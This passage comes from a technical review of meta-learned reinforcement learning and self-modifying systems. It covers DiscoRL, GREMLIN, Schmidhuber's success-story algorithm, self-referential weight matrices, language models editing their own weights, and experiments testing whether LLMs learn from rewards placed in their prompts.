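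Luo also found that comparisons between learning rules can be unfair when the rules train on different amounts of old experience. When the effects of the actions were reversed halfway through training, Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN, a standard hand-written algorithm that learns the value of each action. But DQN had been training on a larger store of old experience, most of it now misleading. When both had stores of the same size, DQN did slightly better.

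### Other ways to find a rule

In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several alternatives to meta-gradients for finding a learning rule, using the same problems for each. They trained neural networks as rules, mostly by evolution, then trained other networks and searched for short formulas to imitate those rules. They also asked a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to propose rules as code, told it how each one had performed and asked for a better one.

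The language model needed far fewer trials than the other methods. When it started from PPO, its rules did worse than the learned networks on the training tasks but better on new ones, probably because they stayed close to PPO. The model failed badly on a learned optimiser with many unusual inputs, and many of its proposals produced errors. It couldn't be tried on LPG because no hand-written algorithm was similar enough to start from. The search for formulas also failed when there were many inputs. Training a network of the same size to imitate the learned one often improved transfer slightly and needed no further interaction with the environments.

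Goldie and colleagues conclude that neural rules are the most scalable, and that a language model is usually the better choice for a rule with a few easily understood inputs and a good starting point. But they ran each search only once, and the language model had the advantage of step sizes tuned separately for each environment. Its failures are also dated, since the model used, o3-mini, was far weaker than the models of late 2026. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) extends this approach by searching over complete executable update rules, but still keeps the policy's architecture, the optimiser and the training loop fixed.

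### Discovery in random worlds

If rules improve with more environments, the supply of human-made games could become a limit. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) addressed the choice of environments by adapting a curriculum of grid worlds to the rule as it improved. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, replaced human-designed games altogether. The state of each GREMLIN game is a list of 32 numbers, and a neural network with random weights determines how it changes after each of four possible actions. The reward is

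−½ × (1 if the action differs from a hidden strategy, otherwise 0) + ½ × f(next state),

where the hidden strategy and f are also random networks. Most such games would be worthless for learning, so Gaspard kept only those where a standard algorithm could learn to beat simple patterns, such as always repeating one action. Sixteen of the survivors served as the training set.

Gaspard then ran DiscoRL's discovery procedure from random weights for 225 million steps. Discovering Disco57 had taken about 34 billion, although its agents had the harder job of learning from images. To test the rule, Gaspard froze it and trained new agents with it on 26 games: the 16 training games, 4 more random ones and 6 that people had designed. The discovered rule did better than the untrained rule on all 26. On the four new random games, its agents scored 96% of the way from random play to DQN.

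The gains on human-designed games were real but much less reliable. These are average returns over five agents, where higher is better:

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
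| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

On Space Invaders, three of GREMLIN's five agents came close to DQN's average, and the other two did worse than agents with the untrained rule. Discovery was run only once, so how often the method would work is unknown. Still, an outer loop found a rule that helps on real games without training on any, although people had designed the family of random games and screened the individual games.

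Disco103 lost to DQN on four of the six games in the table. This doesn't contradict the DiscoRL results, because Gaspard used small networks, short training and the console's memory contents instead of images. But the rule that does best on a large benchmark may not do best on a small problem.

### A partner who is also learning

DiscoRL's agents learned alone, in games whose rules stayed the same. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) used Disco103 to train agents alongside partners that were also learning. They compared it mainly with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams.

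A rising team score doesn't show that both members have improved. Luo and Li therefore saved each agent before and after training and tested every combination. In a short navigation task, the trained pair scored 1.07 more than the untrained pair. But when they paired the agent trained with Disco103 with its partner's untrained version, the score was 0.12 lower than the untrained pair's. The improvement had come from the partner and from behavior that worked only within the trained pair.

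With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO on average return, both with its own partner and with ten unfamiliar ones. But its agents completed the task with unfamiliar partners only 46% of the time, compared with 95% for MAPPO. They tended to get near their goals without reaching them, which earns a good return but doesn't complete the task. Their completion rate rose to 56% when the partner learned in a separate copy of the world and so could not adapt to them.

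The opposite held in a task where one agent shelters the other from the wind. There, Disco103 did well only if the partner learned from their shared experience. In the cooking game *Overcooked*, Disco103 was more flexible than MAPPO, averaging a return of 10.0 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 3.0 for MAPPO. Disco103 can therefore be used in a setting that its discovery did not include, but neither method is better in every task.

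Luo and Li also had an outer loop continue adapting a discovered rule, this time with a learning partner present. In navigation, agents trained with the adapted rules gained less on average with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with the original rule in all four conditions tested, so further adaptation does not always improve a rule. In a longer experiment, they adapted 48 rules across four agent lifetimes each, which they describe as "recursively meta-evolved", though the procedure that adapted the rules stayed the same throughout. They report that the rules' weights moved a long way, but that distance measures how much the rules changed, not whether they improved.

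### Better rules and better ways of finding them

DiscoRL is strong evidence that an outer loop can improve learning from reward. The rule it found beat the best hand-written ones on a benchmark that researchers had worked on for years, and it trained successful agents in games that weren't used to discover it. GREMLIN, run on a small budget, supports the same conclusion because its rule differs from the untrained one only in what the outer loop changed.

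None of these experiments shows improver gain, because the outer loop was again fixed. Agents learned faster as DiscoRL's meta-network improved, but the outer loop computed meta-gradients in the same way throughout. The language model in Goldie's comparison was also fixed, so finding a good rule did not change its ability to find another.

The 2020 experiment comes closest to a stronger claim. Oh and colleagues note that LPG beat A2C, a hand-written policy-gradient algorithm, on most of LPG's training environments. They conclude that a discovered rule can outperform the outer algorithm that discovered it, which was also a policy gradient. But the comparison used LPG and A2C to train agents to collect objects in toy worlds. The experiment did not use LPG to train a learning rule, which is the outer algorithm's job. Testing for improver gain here would require running discovery twice, once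 with the hand-written outer algorithm and once with the discovered rule in its place.

There is no strong reason to expect the discovered rule to do better. Discovered rules work best on problems like those they were trained on, and training a learning rule is very different from playing a video game. Even on LunarLander, which is a game, Disco103 scores half as much as DQN.

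## Networks that change their own weights

DiscoRL's meta-network changes the weights of other networks but not its own. A self-modifying system can also change the part of itself that makes the changes. One bad change can then spoil every later one, so its designers need a way to favour useful changes.

### The success-story algorithm

*Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Schraudolph, 1997) defines a learner's policy as everything the learner can change, and calls the policy self-modifying if it includes parts of the learning algorithm. The success-story algorithm selects which of a self-modifying policy's changes to keep. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes the algorithm in detail.

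The learner has a single life, and its clock never restarts. Before it changes its policy, it stores the old values so that it can restore them. From time to time it runs a test and sets a checkpoint, which records the time and the total reward so far. Write R(t) for the total reward by time t, and t₁, t₂ and so on for the surviving checkpoints, oldest first. The changes survive only if

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

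So the average reward since each checkpoint must be higher than the average since the one before it.

Suppose a learner has collected a total reward of 40 by time 100. It set checkpoints at time 50, when its total was 15, and at time 80, when its total was 32. Its average reward is 40/100 = 0.4 since time 0, 25/50 = 0.5 since the first checkpoint and 8/20 = 0.4 since the second. The last average should be above 0.5, so the algorithm undoes every change made since time 80 and deletes that checkpoint. It keeps the changes made between times 50 and 80 because the average since time 50 is higher than the average since time 0.

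A change gets credit for all the reward that follows it, including reward due to later changes. It can therefore be kept even if its only benefit is to make later changes better. Time spent learning also counts, so a slow learning method has to lead to enough extra reward to make up for the time it takes.

The algorithm's weakness is that it evaluates each change using a single number from a single lifetime. If the tasks in the example became harder at time 80, the learner will undo the last change even if it helped. If the tasks become easier, a useless change can survive. A learner that never changes anything also passes the test. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that no scheme can guarantee rising reward in every environment, and that they cannot predict in general how fast a learner will improve.

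### Experiments with self-modifying programs

In one experiment, people wrote the learning routine, and the success-story algorithm only filtered the routine's changes. An agent searched for short programs that would take it to as many as seven goals in a maze. After each success, the routine made the instructions in the successful program more probable. The agent needed 873,000 steps per run with the algorithm and 1.82 million without it. At the end, 63 changes remained in force with the algorithm and 996 without it. Some of the gain came from undoing changes that suited the fifth goal too closely and made the sixth harder to find.

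In another experiment, the learner changed its own policy, which was a table of probabilities for choosing instructions such as add, subtract and multiply. It could change the policy only through one instruction, which raised the probability of some other entry in the table by 15%. The table also included probabilities for this instruction, so the learner could change how often it changed itself and which entries it changed.

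The learner earned a reward for each correct value of a series of functions, which progressed from x + y to (x + y − z)⁸. After about 100 million trials, it computed the last function almost perfectly with two subtractions and three squarings. Random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ trials. The learner had made about 500,000 self-modifications, of which about 200 survived.

Random search is a weak comparison, though, because it doesn't benefit from practising on easier functions first. A fixed learning rule given the same series of functions would have been a fairer one. The learner did use its self-modifying instruction much more often early in the run than near the end, when there was little left to learn. But Schmidhuber and colleagues say it is hard to tell how far it used self-modification to improve self-modification. The learner took x, y and z as inputs but not reward, which acted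 through the checkpoint test.

The hardest task involved two agents in a world of 600 × 500 pixels. One had to find a key and open a door for the other, which then had to find a second key and open a second door before either could reach the goal. The agent that reached the goal received a reward of 5 and the other received 3. A trial took about 300,000 steps at first and about 5,000 after 130,000 trials, averaged over four simulations. Several versions of a standard reinforcement learning method failed on this task. In *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms*, Schmidhuber attributes the improvement to self-modifications only, although people wrote the checkpoint test that determined which modifications were kept.

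These results show that self-modification combined with a good filter can solve hard problems. They don't establish improver gain, because the learners may have improved only at their tasks.

### A modern self-referential weight matrix

Schmidhuber's 1993 network could change roughly one weight at a time. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, built a version that changes many at once. A single matrix W turns each input x into four things:

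(y, k, q, β) = W φ(x).

Here y is the output, and the other three specify how W should change. The function φ turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. The matrix then becomes

W′ = W + σ(β) × (W φ(q) − W φ(k)) ⊗ φ(k),

where σ(β) is a step size between 0 and 1, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. Suppose φ(k) puts all its weight on the first column of W and φ(q) puts all its weight on the second, with a step size of 0.5. The new first column is then halfway between the old first column and the second. Since k, q and β come from the same matrix, this change also affects how the matrix will change itself at the next step.

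As in the 1993 network, gradient descent trains only the starting values of W.

DeltaNet is a natural comparison for the self-referential matrix. It has a similar design, but one set of its weights stays fixed and reprograms another. The two networks did about equally well at classifying a new image after seeing a few labelled ones. With five examples per class on a standard test, the self-referential matrix scored 61.4% and DeltaNet 62.7%. When the images suddenly switched from handwritten characters to photographs, the self-referential matrix did better on the photographs, scoring 53.3% against DeltaNet's 50.4%. One would expect an advantage here, since only the self-referential matrix can change how it adapts.

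Irie and colleagues also trained single networks to play six ProcGen games. The table gives average normalised scores, where higher is better.

| Network | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 22.5 | 16.4 |
| LSTM | 28.3 | 15.7 |
| Self-referential matrix, changes switched off | 27.0 | 15.3 |
| Self-referential matrix, reset every 50 steps | 28.5 | 16.1 |
| DeltaNet | 35.0 | 18.6 |
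| Self-referential matrix | 34.6 | 20.0 |

The network clearly benefited from changing its weights, but only when it kept the changes for a whole episode. Its lead over DeltaNet on new levels is less certain, because the scores came from three training runs and varied by almost two points. These tests removed the weight changes but not the reward, so they don't show whether the network was learning from reward or from what was on the screen.

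Irie and colleagues did not specifically test for self-improvement, leaving that to future work. They also warn that the network's changes to its own weights are not guaranteed to preserve the objective it was trained for.

### Learning without forgetting

If a network keeps rewriting the same weights, new learning may erase old learning. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, trained self-referential networks on pairs of image-classification tasks, A and then B. The usual outer-loop objective measures only how well the network does on A after seeing A, and on B after seeing B. With this objective, accuracy on A fell to about 20%, chance level with five classes, after the network learned B. Erasing A was apparently the easiest solution for gradient descent to find.

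Adding a third term, for doing well on A after learning B, led the networks to preserve what they knew. After extra training on sequences of five tasks, one network reached 84.5% on a standard series of five digit-recognition tasks, while the best hand-written method in the comparison reached 71.0%. None of these methods could store old examples to practise on again.

The advantage did not extend to larger problems. When Irie and colleagues put self-referential layers on top of a pre-trained image model, the combined model scored 68.3% on a simplified version of a harder benchmark. Methods designed for pre-trained models score about 84% to 87% on the full version. All these networks received correct labels instead of rewards.

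Similar layers now appear in larger designs. The Hope architecture in *Nested Learning* (2025) combines a self-modifying layer with memory modules that change at different speeds. *VisionHOPE* (2026) adapts the self-modifying layer to images and has to control the size of its updates, because they are unstable when unrestricted.

### Fitness monotonic execution

Kirsch and Schmidhuber wanted to do without gradient descent even for the starting weights. Their method, fitness monotonic execution, works as follows:

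1. Put one network with random weights into a pool.
2. Choose a network from the pool, favouring those with a higher average reward.
3. Run it for 1,000 steps, during which it rewrites its own weights with a formula very similar to the one above.
4. Add the resulting network to the pool and return to step 2.

Each network calculates all changes to its own weights. The earlier version of a network stays in the pool, so a harmful change wastes some running time but does no lasting damage. Two runs of the same network can produce different successors, because chance affects its actions and sometimes the environment. To limit storage, the pool keeps only the 100 most recent networks in each of 100 score bands. The success-story algorithm follows a single history and returns to an earlier state when results are poor, whereas this method explores many histories.

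In the first task, the network chose between two levers, one of which always gave a reward of 1 and the other 0. After about 40 self-modifications, the method found a network that always pulled the better lever. Kirsch and Schmidhuber compared this with hill climbing, which kept the same selection scheme but replaced the self-modifications with random noise of a carefully chosen size. Hill climbing was just as fast, so although a random network can find a good version of itself by chance, its own changes were no more useful here than noise.

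On cart-pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the self-modifying networks improved faster than hill climbing and learned to balance the pole for about 100 steps. Kirsch and Schmidhuber suggest that selection had favoured networks that were good at changing themselves as well as those good at balancing.

This would be improver gain, but there is a simpler explanation. The update formula changes many weights in a coordinated way, and such changes may suit cart-pole better than independent noise from the start. The self-modifications could then beat noise without getting better themselves. One could test this by taking an early and a late network with the same score and comparing how quickly their successors improve. The scores need to match because the same weights determine both how well a network balances the pole and how it changes itself.

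### Removing the reward

In the last experiment, the better lever changed at random intervals, so no fixed choice could keep working. The method produced networks that switched levers after a change when they received their reward as an input, but the networks failed to adapt when Kirsch and Schmidhuber removed that input.

Reward had two roles, as it does in RL². It determined which networks ran more often, and it gave each network the result of its last pull as an input. The ablation removed only the second role. Selection still favoured networks with more reward, but it couldn't signal to a running network that the levers had just changed places. The result extends the evidence from earlier reward ablations to networks that rewrite their own weights, but it doesn't show that receiving reward as input made the networks better at improving themselves.

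Kirsch and Schmidhuber call their evaluation "minimalistic". The tasks were tiny, the networks had three layers of 32 units, and the learning curves for the fixed levers and cart-pole came from five random seeds. They also leave open whether their selection rule is a simple outer optimiser. In their view, an optimiser normally specifies how solutions change, but here the networks do that themselves.

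It seems more accurate to count fitness monotonic execution as an optimiser. Hill climbing is an optimiser by any ordinary definition, and the version in this comparison differs from fitness monotonic execution only in where the changes come from. People still wrote the selection rule, the update formula and the network's design, but the method does move one important part of optimisation, generating new candidates, into the network.

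### Networks that produce their own mutations

Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues (2025), in *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves*, used evolution to do something similar. A hypernetwork is a network whose outputs are the weights of another network. Theirs produced the weights of a controller. It also produced random changes to copies of itself, and it could alter the mutation rate. In each generation, the best third of the population survived and each survivor had two offspring.

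They tested it on a cart-pole task in which the controls reversed after 600 generations and returned to normal after 1,000. After both changes, the population recovered a perfect score of 500 steps in all ten runs. None of five other evolutionary methods, including two that also adapted their mutation rates, did so consistently. Differences within the population grew after each change and later shrank, as expected if mutation rates were responding to the changes. On a four-legged robot, the method reached scores above 2,000, where standing still earns about 1,000 and the maximum is about 4,000.

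This is better evidence that a system can usefully adjust its own way of changing. But the rival methods evolved the controller's weights directly, so some of the advantage may come from using a hypernetwork at all. Freezing the part that generates mutations would show how much comes from adjusting it. The hypernetwork generates mutations from a description of its own structure, which takes much more computation than drawing random numbers. Reward affects the hypernetwork only through selection.

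### Language models that edit themselves

Language models can also take part in changing their weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model read a passage and wrote its own training material about it. After training on this material by gradient descent, the model answered questions about the passage without seeing it. An outer loop reinforced the kinds of material that led to better answers. Accuracy was 32.7% without training on the passage, 39.7% with material from the model before the outer loop, and 47.0% after two rounds of the loop. Further rounds brought diminishing returns.

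The outer loop therefore made the model better at writing lessons for itself. During this training, however, each lesson updated only a temporary copy of the model, which the researchers discarded after testing. The updates did not accumulate to make the model better at writing later lessons. When the researchers applied a series of lessons to one model, it gradually forgot the earlier passages.

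In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a 27-billion-parameter model edit its own weights without gradient descent. They gave it access to the weights, its graded answers to practice math problems, and the ability to run code and test itself. In each session, the model could propose an edit, get the result on held-out problems, and then submit or withdraw the edit. It withdrew in five of the first eight sessions. The best edit added 0.5 to one type of parameter throughout the network and raised accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 percentage points. Much of the gain seems to come from finishing more answers, since the original model often repeated itself until it ran out of space.

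Model size mattered a great deal. Under an earlier version of the procedure, a model with 2 billion parameters made no edit, and models with 4 and 9 billion added random noise to their weights and stopped solving problems. The largest model also partly repaired a copy of itself after the researchers overwrote part of one matrix with noise. Accuracy rose from 0 to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The model found the damaged matrix but also altered 19 undamaged ones. Its change to the damaged matrix alone would have raised accuracy to 55.0%.

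The edits didn't compound, because every session started from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the last one. Fan and colleagues report that accuracy only rose over the eight sessions, but three independent edits of different quality would come out in rising order by chance one time in six. No edited model edited itself again, so the sessions didn't test for improver gain either.

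## Whether language models learn from rewards they are shown

Few language models edit their own weights. Developers much more often leave the weights unchanged and put past attempts and their scores in the prompt, hoping that the next attempt will be better. The model then receives reward as an input, as the recurrent networks of 2016 did, although nobody trained it to use reward this way. Scores often rise from one attempt to the next, but seeing earlier attempts might help the model regardless of their scores. To test whether the scores matter, researchers need to change them and keep everything else the same.

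### Choosing between levers

The simplest tests use lever problems, which researchers call bandits. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a choice among five buttons. One button gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button early in more than 60% of runs and never returned to it. Only one of the many combinations of model and prompt explored well. It used GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted that the model should explore, let it reason step by step, and gave it the average reward of each button so far. The same prompt failed when it listed the raw history instead of the averages, so a program outside the model had been doing part of the learning.

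Later models did better but still had limits. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) reports that models could pick good actions from past results on small problems but did worse on moderately sized ones. The paper also reports that reasoning models did better than other models of the same size.

A language model also reads the names of the options, which a standard bandit algorithm ignores. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested how names affect choices among three options that paid about 75, 50 and 25. They scaled regret from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst). The table gives results for the version in which each option's payout was fixed.

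| Learner | Meaningless names | "Highest" pays most | "Lowest" pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The results in the column for meaningless names are good evidence that these models learn from reward. Nothing else distinguishes the options, so a learner that ignored the rewards would average 0.5. Two of the models did about as well as UCB1. But a misleading name could override the reward. In a version about recommending clothes, OLMo had a regret of 1.00, so it chose the worst option every time. The models also explored much more when all the rewards were negative, even though the differences between the options were the same. They apparently judged a reward partly by whether it looked like a good score.

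### The case that reward is enough

Song, Moeini and colleagues argued in *Reward Is Enough* (2025) that language models can learn from rewards in their prompts on much richer tasks. After each attempt, their program adds the attempt and its numerical reward to the prompt. The model then tries again, with alternating instructions to try something completely different or to use past attempts to get a higher reward.

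One of the tasks was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 give 4 × (9 − (13 − 10)). GPT-4.1 made the attempts and, with a different prompt, also scored each step by how likely it was to lead to 24. When it received these scores, it solved 90% of the puzzles at least once in 50 attempts, compared with 49% when the attempts were independent and 47% when it criticised its own work in words instead. The method also did better than the alternatives on creative writing and on ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments.

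To check whether the rewards mattered, Song and colleagues set them all to zero, and performance dropped. This is a weak control, because a reward of zero still indicates that an attempt failed, even when it was nearly right. Performance was also much worse when they removed the rewards and told the model only to explore, but this changed the instructions as well as the rewards.

A better test used 30 scientific papers published after the model's training data ended. GPT-4.1 mini saw only a paper's title and had to reproduce its abstract. Its reward measured how much of the real abstract's wording it had recovered. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44 on average, while the model that saw its rewards reached 0.59 after 200 rounds. The model could not have memorised these abstracts, so the reward was its main source of information about them. However, a longer attempt recovers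 more words whether or not it is closer to the original. Part of the gain may therefore come from length, and repeating the test with random rewards would show how much.

Song and colleagues also examined Qwen3-32B's attention heads, the components that control which earlier text the model draws on. They labelled past attempts with random rewards of 1 or 10 and measured how much attention each attempt received. Attention varied significantly with the reward in 597 of 2,048 heads, whereas chance alone would produce about 102. The reward therefore affects the model's attention, but this doesn't establish that the reward improves the model's next answer, let alone that the model wants reward.

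Such systems do not always need an outside judge. *TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) rewards each answer for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers to the same question. The method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition from 7.9% to 18.8%. But the model also wrote comments on its answers and chose the final answer by vote, so the gain can't be credited to the rewards alone.

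### Changing the rewards

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, ran the controls that the positive case lacked. In their main experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B made 50 attempts at each of 40 problems from two sets of programming exercises, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and 10 attempts at each of 40 ScienceWorld tasks. The reward for a program was the share of tests it passed. Each new prompt contained earlier attempts at the same task, with one of four treatments of the rewards:

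- the true rewards,
- reversed rewards, so that the best attempt appeared to be the worst,
- random rewards, or
- no rewards at all.

The model clearly beat a version that made every attempt without any memory, whether its rewards were true, reversed, random or missing. It did slightly worse with reversed rewards than with true ones on the programming exercises, but replacing true rewards with random ones or removing them made no detectable difference on any task.

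On HumanEval+, the pass rate was 3.7 percentage points higher with true rewards than with no rewards, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.6 to 13.0 points. The true rewards may therefore not have helped at all, or they may have raised the pass rate by as much as 13 points.

In this experiment, the rewards could also influence which attempts the model made and so what later prompts contained. Kwon and colleagues removed this complication in a second experiment by giving every version of the prompt the same five attempts. They tested six models on 60 programming problems, which makes 360 pairs of problem and model:

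| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards did not beat having no memory | 213 | 59.2% |
| True rewards beat having no memory, but not both random and reversed rewards | 133 | 36.9% |
| True rewards beat all three | 14 | 3.9% |

Only the last 14 pairs count as sensitive to reward, out of 147 in which memory helped. If the rewards made no difference and scores never tied, true rewards would still come first among the three versions at least a third of the time, or in about 49 pairs. Ties must therefore have been common, probably because the model solved many of these problems whatever the rewards were. Such problems can't show whether true rewards help, so the count of 14 is less informative than it looks.

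The third experiment measured how reward affects a model's tendency to repeat itself. The prompt contained ten attempts, and the team calculated how much including an attempt raised its probability. With no rewards shown, including the worst attempt raised its log-probability by 0.416 per token (a word or part of a word), making each token about 1.5 times as probable. Adding rewards changed this increase by at most 0.058, or about 14%.

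These changes were all in the direction that reinforcement learning would predict. A true low reward made the worst attempt less likely, and a false high reward made it more likely. The 14% compares a false reward with no reward, but the difference between a true and a false reward for the worst attempt was 0.114, which is 27% of the effect of showing it. When the team counted how often the model reproduced its best attempt, reward mattered more than exposure. The rate was 1.1% without memory, 1.8% with the attempt in the prompt and 3.0% with the true rewards included as well.

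Still, other features of the prompt mattered far more. Moving the best attempt to the end raised the rate at which the model repeated it from 3.0% to more than 13%. Telling the model to try something different barely reduced its copying. The attempts didn't have to make sense. On MBPP+, the model's average score was 0.245 when the prompt contained its own past programs, 0.243 when the lines of those programs were in the wrong order, and 0.122 when the programs came from a different problem. Kwon and colleagues conclude that this is ordinary in-context learning from examples, with a reward attached, and should not be called reinforcement learning.

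### Why the results differ

In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) found the opposite when they altered rewards. Their models sorted short texts into up to 150 categories and were told after each answer whether it was right. On questions from bank customers, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 6.2% to 72.2%. The models barely improved when the rewards were removed or reversed. They could learn even when the category names were meaningless labels, but only with rewards.

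The tasks differ in how much the model can work out without the reward. Nothing in a label such as "label1042" indicates which questions belong to it, so the model can only find out from feedback. The same is true of the levers with meaningless names. But a model that reads a programming problem already knows a lot about what a good solution looks like, and old attempts may remind it of a useful approach whether or not they passed the tests. Kwon's results are therefore strong evidence that improvement over repeated attempts doesn't prove learning from reward, but much weaker evidence that language models can't learn from it.

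Much of the learning in Monea's experiments also took place outside the model. The simplest version of the method did not learn effectively when the prompt included both right and wrong answers, but it worked when a program deleted the wrong ones, leaving a growing list of correct examples. The reward then served mainly to filter the examples, and the model followed them, which language models are known to do well. A second version, which showed the model a random selection of past answers, could still learn to some extent when wrong answers were included.

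The form of the reward may matter too. Monea and colleagues told their models in words whether an answer was right, while Kwon's main experiments used numbers. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with words such as "failure" and "partial success", performance was clearly worse with reversed rewards than with true ones. Song's ScienceWorld prompts gave a reward after each action, which showed which steps had helped, whereas Kwon's gave one total for each attempt.

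Reasoning is another likely factor. Kwon's standard prompts asked only for code or a single action. In one variation, the model wrote a short thought before answering. It then repeated its best attempt 5.7% of the time and its worst 1.3%, compared with 3.0% and 2.5% without the thought. This suggests thinking helped the model use the rewards, but the model might also have recognised the better program without them.

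Kwon and colleagues tested six models, ranging from 4 billion parameters to mid-range commercial systems such as GPT-5 mini. They ran the main experiment on only one of these and partly repeated it on a second. They note that they did not test models with more than 100 billion parameters, models trained to learn from reward in their prompts, or systems that turn past attempts into written lessons. The tasks were short, and the rewards rarely conflicted with what the model would have chosen anyway. A stronger model might make better use of a reward, or it might need the reward less because it can judge its own attempts, so these results shouldn't be extended to the best current models without a new test.

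### Training models to improve across attempts

If language models use feedback poorly by default, they can be trained to use it. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adapts RL² to language models in a system called LaMer. In each trial, the model has up to three attempts at the same task from the same starting position, and the trial ends when it succeeds. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to try next. The next prompt contains the earlier attempts and reflections.

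Ordinary training gives an action credit only for reward in the same attempt. LaMer also gives it credit for later attempts:

credit = reward still to come in this attempt + γ × (reward in the next attempt) + γ² × (reward in the one after).

Suppose γ is 0.6 and the model fails twice, then earns a reward of 1. If we ignore the smaller discount within each attempt, its actions in the first attempt get 0.36 credit and those in the second get 0.6, whereas in ordinary training they would get none. As in RL², this encourages the model to explore in its early attempts. The reward in the next attempt also trains the model to write useful reflections.

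The team trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks: Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes; Minesweeper, a game about avoiding hidden mines; and WebShop, a simulated online store. The main comparison was with GiGPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that LaMer uses in its outer loop, applied here to single attempts. Both methods used the same number of attempts per update, but LaMer took about twice as long to train. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt and within three attempts.

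| Agent | Sokoban | Minesweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with reflections | 6.4 → 12.1 | 5.5 → 9.8 | 2.7 → 3.5 |
| GiGPO | 41.6 → 44.1 | 52.0 → 55.1 | 73.4 → 75.2 |
| LaMer | 42.4 → 55.9 | 44.1 → 74.4 | 67.8 → 89.1 |

LaMer did worse than GiGPO on the first attempt at Minesweeper and WebShop but much better after three attempts. It also did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on types of household tasks that were not in its training, solving 81.0% of those that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1%.

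The rise in success from one attempt to three could occur without learning within a trial, because any agent that varies its behaviour gets more chances to succeed. If every Minesweeper board were equally hard, an agent with no memory and a 44.1% chance on each attempt would solve 82.5% within three attempts. Real boards differ in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower. But Jiang and colleagues found that LaMer's behaviour was more varied than that of the agents trained on single attempts, which could explain part of its advantage. Erasing the trained model's memory between attempts would separate the effect of varied behaviour from that of learning within a trial.

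Some evidence suggests that the memory itself helps. Models trained with only their reflections in memory solved 56.4% of the Sokoban puzzles, while models trained with only the record of their earlier attempts solved 34.8%. On all three tasks, reflections alone also worked slightly better than reflections together with the record. This fits Kwon's finding that raw attempts encourage copying, and suggests that a model benefits from writing down what it learned from a failure.

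Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, changed what the outer loop rewards. MAGE rewards each attempt for its improvement on the one before. If R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the rewards of three attempts, the total is

R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃.

Only the last attempt counts in this sum, so the model can lose the first two and still score well if it learns enough from them. In practice, MAGE discounts later attempts, so the terms do not cancel exactly. MAGE also trains the model against various opponents in noughts and crosses and a simple form of poker without telling it which opponent it faces, so it has to work out the opponent's habits from earlier games and exploit them.

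MAGE reached a success rate of 67.2% in noughts and crosses, compared with 60.2% for LaMer and 41.4% for GiGPO. On WebShop it reached 100%, compared with 70.3% for LaMer and 79.7% for GiGPO. The comparison with LaMer depends heavily on the set-up, since the LaMer paper had reported 89.1% on WebShop with the same base model and only three attempts. In poker, MAGE and GiGPO tied at 65.6%. These scores also count a task as solved if any attempt so far has succeeded, so they have the same weakness as LaMer's.

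### The missing reward ablation

Neither paper's main experiments include a reward ablation. Jiang and colleagues varied the discount γ and the contents of the memory. Yang and colleagues compared several reward formulas, but these changed only how the outer loop trained the model, not the feedback in its prompt. It is therefore unclear how much either system learns from reward and how much from the rest of its history. In Minesweeper, for example, a model that hits a mine can remember the mine's location without a score.

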